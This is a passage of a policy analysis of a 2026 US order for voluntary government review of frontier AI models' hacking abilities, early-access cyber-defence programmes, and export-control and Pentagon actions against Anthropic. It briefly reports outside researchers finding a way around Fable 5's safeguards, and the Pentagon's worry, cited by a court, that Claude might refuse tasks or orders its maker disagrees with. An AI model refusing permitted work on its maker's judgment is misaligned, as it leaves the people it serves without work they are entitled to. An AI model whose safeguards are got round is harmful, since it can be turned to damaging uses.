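The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, since nobody can recall published weights. A partner stage could work for open models too. For example, the developer could give Heron to the hospital software makers in March and publish the weights in April. The best argument for the exclusion is that including open models would mostly affect American developers. Officials in Washington worry most about open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. There is still a reason to invite American developers, since a voluntary invitation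 places little burden on them.

The reported preference for nearly finished models is easier to explain, because the government would test something close to what customers will use. But clause (b) allows a developer to ask about a model "under development", and an early warning leaves more time to strengthen its safeguards. Testing only at the end also misses the months in which a company uses an unreleased model internally. The framework may partly address this, as Fortune cites a report that employees would have limited access to a model during the review, and takes this to mean the developer's own staff. But the restriction would apply for only 30 days.

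### Heron's route through the review

Heron's developer first has to decide whether to approach the government. Its executives can't look up the threshold, so they can only guess from their own tests whether Heron might cross it. They can legally choose not to approach the government and keep their launch dates.

Suppose Heron's developer asks for a determination in January. The government then has to measure Heron's hacking ability, presumably by testing the model or relying on the developer's results. The order doesn't specify which. It provides for the 30 days of access only once a model is covered, so any testing for the determination would come earlier, and the government could have access to Heron for more than 30 days in total. The developer can still withdraw its request.

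In February the NSA's director decides that Heron is covered. If the developer disagrees, it has little basis for a challenge because the record is classified and no public standard exists. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that companies will have limited ability to challenge a designation. Formally, this matters less than it would under a licensing law because the designation creates no duty, so the developer can end the discussion and release the model.

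The developer chooses to give the government access from 1 March, but it could have offered ten days of access or refused. Whether it can end access early after signing the confidentiality terms depends on those terms, which are unpublished.

On 20 March the testers report that Heron can use one stolen password to reach a hospital's patient database. The executives have 11 days before the hospital software makers are due to receive the model. They can add filters, postpone the release or do nothing, and Section 3 gives the government no power to stop them.

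The order also calls for the developer and officials to collaborate on choosing the partners, but it provides no way to settle a disagreement. If officials wanted to add a defence contractor and remove a foreign hospital group, the developer could keep its own list, or skip the partner stage and sell Heron to everyone at once. It needs no one's approval for the public launch on 30 April.

If the director had decided in February that Heron wasn't covered, the review would have ended there. CAISI could still test the model under a separate access agreement.

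Heron's developer can formally refuse at every stage, but refusing may hurt the company. The law firm A&O Shearman expects that participation could become close to compulsory because a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that widely adopted voluntary frameworks tend to become the standard of care, the level of caution that courts and customers expect from a responsible company.

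### GPT-5.6, Astra and the record so far

The government can influence a model's release even without a framework, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, while agencies were still designing the review, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

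OpenAI complied on 26 June, confirming that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. The broad launch followed on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary "in name only", citing this episode and the export controls on Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological development, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June.

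Their case is strong as a description of that summer but weaker as a description of Section 3. OpenAI changed its plans two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and its executives probably didn't ignore the connection. But the request to OpenAI came before the framework existed, and any threat behind it came from export-control law, so Congress could repeal Section 3 without removing that threat.

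Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before releasing it, but this was also before the framework was complete.

The best evidence that a model has gone through the finished review is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 2 September Altman called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Given the timing, officials probably used at least part of the new framework. Neither OpenAI nor the administration has disclosed whether the NSA's director designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long officials had it or what they found.

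In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI, not the government, classified the model as meeting the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's internal safety policy. OpenAI also chose on its own to slow the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

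By December 2026 the administration had still not named any covered frontier model. Its newest public commitments are part of a voluntary accord with six large companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out, starting with 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord doesn't replace the Section 3 review, and the milestones announced that day don't include publishing the framework.

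### Gaps in coverage

According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary design could let a dangerous model through if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Refusal seems the least urgent problem for now, since most large American developers came to the August meetings. But the pressure to participate works best on companies that want federal contracts and good relations with Washington. The review is weakest against a developer in financial trouble whose new model might save it if it launches next week, because that company has much less to lose by staying away.

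The narrow criteria are partly deliberate. Sacks wrote that the framework is meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for "incremental version numbers". This would spare developers a month of review for every small update, which is a reasonable aim when companies release new versions every few weeks. But small improvements add up. If four successive versions of Heron finish a test range in 3, 4, 5 and 6 of 10 attempts, each new version improves only slightly on the one before, but the last succeeds twice as often as the first.

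The order's wording handles this better than Sacks's description of it. A fixed threshold covers every version above it, however small the improvement. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework follows the order's wording or Sacks's.

Thirty days is probably enough to run automated tests like those UK AISI uses, but it may not leave time for a second round. If testers find a way around Heron's safeguards on day 25, the developer has five days to fix the weakness, and nobody outside the company has time to check the fix. A longer review would help, but it would also delay access for the defenders among the trusted partners. Letting the government retest during the partner stage would make more sense, and the order doesn't forbid it.

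The research service also noted that if officials collect sensitive details about the most capable models during the review, the federal systems that store those details become more attractive to spies.

### Rules that smaller developers can't read

Smaller and open-source developers complain that they don't know the rules and their larger competitors do. A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the companies told about the standards can act on them while everyone else has to guess.

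The White House official said that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three largest developers, and Forlini reported that some smaller ones attended. Most small developers also have nothing to submit, because their models are nowhere near the frontier. This partly answers the complaint, but it still matters for the few that are close. Semafor noted that a company that wasn't briefed would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. It would have to decide whether to show the government its most valuable trade secret without having read the confidentiality terms.

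De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that officials could keep the tests secret but publish screening thresholds that developers could check their AI models against. American export controls have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

One possible threshold is the amount of computation used in training. A bill in Congress would set it at 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the European rule only. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before training starts. De Mooy accepts that this is a poor measure of danger, because additional training that uses little computation can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold.

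A capability screen would fit the order better. Officials could invite any developer whose model completes a public cyber range even once to ask for a determination. Because the review is voluntary, a company can avoid it by not applying. It would therefore have little reason to train its model to fail the test, which is the usual objection to publishing one.

De Mooy also wants release to be the default when the review period ends, a written explanation of each decision and a right of appeal. Clause (c) already implies the default, though the GPT-5.6 episode shows why developers would like it stated explicitly. An explanation would be more valuable, since a developer can't fix a weakness it hasn't been told about.

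### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. On this reading, nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake in the benchmark.

The concern is practical, since even the 2024 government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had bugs in some of their tasks. Outside researchers can find such errors in published tests but not in classified ones.

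Liu slightly overstates the problem, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark and the director has to consult several other officials before deciding. But they all belong to the same administration, and none of them is responsible for checking the NSA's measurements.

The proposed remedy is for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and working relationships with the agencies involved. Because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this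 arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

An extra assessor takes time and money, which Liu considers manageable because the centres already have contracts, buildings and staff. Time is the harder part in a review of at most 30 days. The centres could largely avoid this problem by checking the benchmark before any company submits a model. They could try the tasks, look for broken ones and estimate how often the benchmark would misclassify a model near the threshold. Liu's proposal to have them assess "evaluation standards" seems to allow for this.

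The centres are less independent than the proposal suggests. They don't need the developers' money, but they rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A laboratory that depends on defence contracts may hesitate to tell the agency that its threshold is badly chosen. It would be good at finding technical errors but less reliable if the agency wanted a particular answer, though it would still be better than no outside check.

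### Who counts as a trusted partner

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond their purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A hospital network and a power company would qualify, but so might a bank's software supplier, a university laboratory or an allied government. Axios could not find out whether any foreign government would be eligible. By early August, roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models through that summer's informal arrangements, according to De Mooy. The criteria for choosing them were also unpublished.

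Early access is valuable for reasons other than defence. A security company that gets Heron a month before its competitors can use it to win customers, and Ropes & Gray warns that the arrangement could create tiers of companies with different access to the best models. Politics could also affect who gets access. Tom's Hardware quoted Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that the government's involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving one party's national committee as a partner before an election and leaving out the other's. The order's text doesn't ensure that anyone outside the process would find out.

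The alternative is to let developers decide alone who gets access, as Anthropic did when it first restricted Mythos. Developers have their own commercial favourites, and they know less than CISA about which water utilities are in trouble. Officials have good reason to take part in the choice and to explain how they make it.

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For Heron, the criteria might require an applicant to maintain software used in many hospitals and have engineers who can fix the flaws the model finds. A small company could then show that it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it had met. Publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about the classified benchmark, and NIST could start work on them before the rest of the framework is public.

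## How early access is meant to strengthen cyber defence

Developers give trusted partners early access to a model so that the partners can repair their software before criminals get a model that can break into it. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, it argued that the ability to break into software would soon spread, possibly to people who were not committed to using it safely.

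Early access strengthens cyber defence only if defenders fix the flaws they find and the fixes are installed. So far, defenders have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

After a model finds a flaw, someone has to confirm it, because models also report mistakes that no attacker could use. The finder then reports it to the software's maintainers, who write a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Finally, each organisation that uses the software, such as a hospital, has to install the patch and remains vulnerable until it does.

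Suppose again that makers of hospital software get Heron on 31 March and the public gets it on 30 April:

| Date | Event | Days since partners got Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Heron flags a flaw in an open-source part of a hospital booking system | 3 |
| 8 April | An engineer confirms the flaw and reports it to the maintainers | 8 |
| 22 April | The maintainers publish a patch | 22 |
| 25 April | Hospital A installs the patch | 25 |
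| 30 April | Heron goes on general sale | 30 |
| 4 June | Hospital B installs the patch | 65 |

The two weeks for writing the patch match the average that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports for serious flaws. Hospital B's 43 days are the median time organisations take to fully fix a known exploited flaw, according to Verizon figures cited by CyberScoop.

Finding, confirming and patching the flaw takes 22 of the 30 days, which leaves a hospital eight days to install the patch. Hospital A installs it with five days to spare. Hospital B is still vulnerable for 35 days after anyone can buy Heron, though that period would have been longer without the head start, because the patch would have come later.

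The danger to Hospital B may even start on 22 April, since attackers can study a published patch to work out which flaw it fixes. ExploitBench tests models on much the same task. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to build attacks on newly discovered flaws within minutes. It also cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that patches lagged behind attacks by an average of seven days.

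The software industry normally allows much more than a month. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic's disclosure policy follows this convention but shortens the target to seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, the company aims to contact an outside coordinator.

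The government reviews the model for up to 30 days before the partners get it, so the review does not add to the defenders' head start.

### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and had about 50 partners by late May. The partners use Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic uses it to search open-source projects and had searched more than 1,000 by May. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who may have little time for security work.

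In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another scheme to form an expanded Cyber Verification Program. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Who can get in | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Defensive work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware |
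| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, as well as defensive work |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids, with the fewest restrictions |

Applicants for the Defense tier need a subscription and an identity check, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The Red Team tier also requires phishing-resistant logins and checks on the business.

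OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, less time than maintainers needed on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Partners could have found plenty of flaws in that time, but they would have struggled to get many fixes installed.

### What Glasswing has found and fixed

The largest figures come from Anthropic and its partners. In October Anthropic reported that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of 33 organisations. Its own search of open-source software had found about 5,500 more. Organisations had released over 9,300 patches, or about 7 for every 100 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the survey covered so few partners, but this is an extrapolation from what those partners reported.

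Fixes by software makers are better evidence, because a company has little reason to patch an imaginary flaw. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 14 of 22 flaws found by the older model as high severity. Google has patched 62 flaws in Chrome that a newer, unreleased Claude model found, also according to Anthropic (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*).

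Outsiders can check the open-source work more easily because Anthropic publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures on a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
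| Flaws patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The share of flaws patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but it is still low, only partly because some flaws were reported recently. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws disclosed by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of them may have been duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

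VulnCheck, a security data company, found far fewer fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 findings. That is 0.6%, but the figure is unfair to maintainers because Anthropic hasn't yet told them about most of the findings. The gap between 217 and 629 is a real problem, though. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had reported a similar gap in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches and its ledger showed 202. Unannounced fixes might explain some of the difference. Anthropic could settle the matter by listing every patch it counts.

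The evidence on accuracy is more favourable to Anthropic, although the model often overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. By May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. Garrity found a larger gap in the ledger, where Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

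It also seems less accurate when nobody reviews the reports first. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner did not describe vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic. This could mean that the flaws weren't very useful to attackers, or that defenders fixed them in time. The programme aims to prevent exploitation, so a low number alone isn't evidence of failure.

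The security writer Bruce Schneier, a harsher critic, denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures it won't explain. CAISI's tests showed Mythos Preview ahead at building exploits, which is a different skill from finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but it could still let an independent auditor check the totals.

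### CISA's directive on patching

Section 2 of the June order covers defence more broadly. It gave the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems 30 days to prioritise protecting their networks, and set the same deadline, 2 July, for CISA's directives and the Treasury's clearinghouse. The personnel office had 60 days to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. The order provided no new money and makes all this work "subject to the availability of appropriations".

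CISA was early. On 10 June it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian agencies how quickly to patch their systems. An agency asks four questions about a flaw:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would it give them partial or total control?

In the most serious cases, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and check whether someone has already used it. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, said that at one agency about 1% of flaws would need a fix within three days and over 60% could wait for the next regular update. Letting those flaws wait should free up staff for the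 urgent cases.

Accounts differ on which flaws the three-day rule covers. Federal News Network reports that a flaw must meet at least three of the criteria, while Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* says it must meet all four. A flaw that a trusted partner has just found usually isn't in the catalogue of exploited flaws yet, so it can't meet all four. On the stricter reading, the fastest deadline would apply only after an attack, too late for the head start from early access to prevent it.

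The directive also can't help when no patch exists, and it concentrates on systems exposed to the internet. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) quotes CISA as saying that intruders inside a network mostly rely on valid logins and badly configured systems. An attacker who starts with a stolen login, as models do in UK AISI's main cyber range, could therefore still get far in a well-patched network.

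Agencies had until 7 December to adopt the new deadlines, so it is too early to know whether they can meet them. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubted in June that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA has already allowed even less time. On 27 October, it gave agencies two days to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The earlier directive on exploited flaws set no penalty for missing its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

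The directive doesn't bind hospitals, banks or utilities, but it will affect some private companies. FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud providers to follow matching rules by the same December date.

CISA's other task under the order is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, but a frontier model may be the wrong tool for many of them. A small hospital runs software that other companies wrote, so it usually can't repair a flaw in the code even if Heron finds one. It can look for weak passwords and unsafe settings, but otherwise it needs the software's maker to supply a patch and someone to install it. ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026) quotes the head of the American Bankers Association, who asked for timely warnings and practical help as well as tools for community banks.

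### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days late. The delay is minor given the short deadline, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators the administration had cut from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials described the clearinghouse at launch as already operating but declined to name the companies taking part.

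Gold Eagle is meant to keep several teams from duplicating the work of finding, reporting and fixing the same flaw. Reports enter through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software sorts and ranks them, then passes them to analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, who may contact the makers of the flawed product and coordinate a fix. The government can add what it knows about attackers' current targets, which could help operators decide what to patch first.

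The Gold Eagle initiative can't order anyone to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. By September, a law firm's alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), said that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon managed it.

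Staffing is a more serious problem. Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability disclosure firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination centre lacked the money for enough analysts. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for review. A three-week wait would use up most of a 30-day head start before anyone began writing a patch.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, argued that the government should instead rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump. There is a case for the Treasury, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But vulnerability reporting depends on trust, and researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the coordination centre for years.

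Companies may also hesitate to report their own flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by doing so. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but according to the law firm's September alert, it was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it. Contracts with Gold Eagle might provide some protection instead, according to the alert.

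### Objections to the early-access approach

Small software projects can't handle large numbers of vulnerability reports, and some are already struggling. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Even if every report were accurate, two a day would be too many for a volunteer who needs a week to fix each flaw.

Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could help by confirming reports and removing duplicates before they reach maintainers. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is somewhat outdated because organisations have become better at using the models. Curl's experience suggests that he is too optimistic, at least about unreviewed reports.

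Even with filtering, people still have to write the patches. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool, customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws, by the company's count. Open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported by late May. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, and it has started a partnership to help maintainers sort reports. Under the June order, by contrast, the budget office is to look for grants for AI that detects flaws. Detection is no longer the bottleneck, so money for maintainers would do more good.

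Another objection is that a central store of unpatched flaws, which Moussouris calls a "bug jackpot", would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder got into systems at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime, in late November 2026. No reported evidence links that breach to Gold Eagle, whose reports go through a platform at Carnegie Mellon, but the breach still weakens any assurance that the government can keep such a collection safe.

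Gold Eagle will probably hold only a small share of known flaws, because most researchers report directly to the software's makers. This limits both its benefit and the damage a breach could do. Anthropic may be the bigger target for now. By VulnCheck's figures, it has about 30,600 unpublished findings, though some are surely false alarms or already fixed. Anthropic would still hold these findings if the government refused to build a clearinghouse. Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by keeping working attack code out of the shared system and deleting technical details once most users have installed a patch.

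Selective access also favours large firms, whose security teams can pass the checks, pay for the models and act on the results. Anthropic replies that its partners' software is so widely used that fixing it protects everyone. This is largely right for browsers and operating systems, which often update automatically. For example, a community bank's employees benefit from a Firefox fix even if they have never heard of Glasswing.

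The reply is weaker for specialised software, such as a program that controls pumps at a few hundred small water utilities. Large partners may have no reason to examine it, and an attacker with Heron might find it easy to break into. The Defense tier lets the utilities apply for access themselves, but few would have staff to do the work. CISA could ask the software's maker to join as a trusted partner, then help the utilities install the patches before Heron's general release.

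## What the government can do when a company or a model falls short

If Heron's developer ignored the testers' warning of 20 March and put the model on sale on 30 April, the June order, which rules out mandatory licensing, would give officials no way to stop the sale. They would need a power from another law. In 2026 the Commerce Department used its control over exports against an AI company, the Pentagon used its control over military purchasing, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a consumer protection inquiry. Congress did not design any of these powers for testing AI models, and only the export controls took a model off the market.

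### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

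At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive had not required a general shutdown.

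Anthropic gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic tested other models and concluded that weaker ones already on sale could produce the same results. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

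The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after it had been off the market for 18 days. It had been on sale for three days before the directive.

The government has confirmed only part of this. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick later wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, though "alignment" could mean many things here.

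This account of the reasons for the directive, the seriousness of the weakness and CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in calling the weakness minor. The company says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so its explanation of the reasons is partly a guess. CAISI could confirm or correct much of this account by publishing its test results.

It isn't clear why American organisations needed approval to use Mythos 5 if the directive barred only foreign nationals. Officials may have wanted assurances about the organisations' foreign employees, but neither side has explained the requirement.

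### How export law can reach a hosted model

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* infers that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department's main authority over products with both civilian and military uses. In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This wording fits Just Security's reading. It also suggests that the June directive had imposed a licence requirement, in which case Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve particular foreign users.

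Export law also applies when a company gives a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic could therefore have needed a licence before giving a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office access to Fable 5.

Most products can be exported to most destinations without a licence. But the department can privately notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The department doesn't have to write a public rule first. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with broader public restrictions.

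Several points remain unsettled because the government has published neither the directive nor its reasoning:

- **Purpose.** Just Security describes the power behind these letters as covering activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The concern Anthropic describes was about hacking. Officials may have seen a connection between the two, or relied on a different part of export law.
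- **Access.** A customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but never the model, whose weights stay on company servers. It is debatable whether this counts as exporting the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to check every route to a controlled model, including internal tools and automated agents. This is prudent advice, but it doesn't settle how far the law reaches.
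- **Breadth.** Earlier letters named particular customers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world. Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier use of export controls against a particular frontier model.
- **Selection.** Just Security could find no clear reason for singling out Anthropic. If OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could produce the same results, as Anthropic says, a security case for restricting only Anthropic's models is hard to see. The government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

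Export controls are also a clumsy way to stop a dangerous release. If Commerce sent the same letter about Heron, a criminal in Ohio could legally keep his account while a hospital's security team in Lyon lost theirs. The developer could keep selling Heron to Americans by checking passports at sign-up, so the letter would stop general sales only if the developer couldn't tell which customers were American.

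The June directive cost defenders something too. Project Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The government is also a large customer, and it can refuse to buy from a developer it doesn't trust. The Pentagon went further than that with Anthropic in a dispute over Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

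On 27 February 2026, after the talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

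Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) explains. The courts reached opposite results:

| Statute | Court | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in Northern California | Unlawful (27 August) | Permanent injunction against the designation |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) | Designation remains in force |

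In California, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company for publicly criticising the government's position. She also found that officials had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works. The company could easily have corrected them if they had let it respond first.

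The D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. It also read the statute before it broadly. The law covers the risk that a supplier may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the court rejected Anthropic's argument that manipulation requires malicious intent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

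The Pentagon has a serious argument. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation needs to know that it won't refuse an order because its maker disagrees with the mission. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by choosing another supplier.

The court's reasoning is awkward for testing, because every AI developer trains its models and most can update them. When testers find a weakness, they rely on the developer to update the model, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5 after the Amazon report. If the ability to change a model and a record of refusals can help make a company a supply chain risk, some of the normal work of making a model safer could count against the company.

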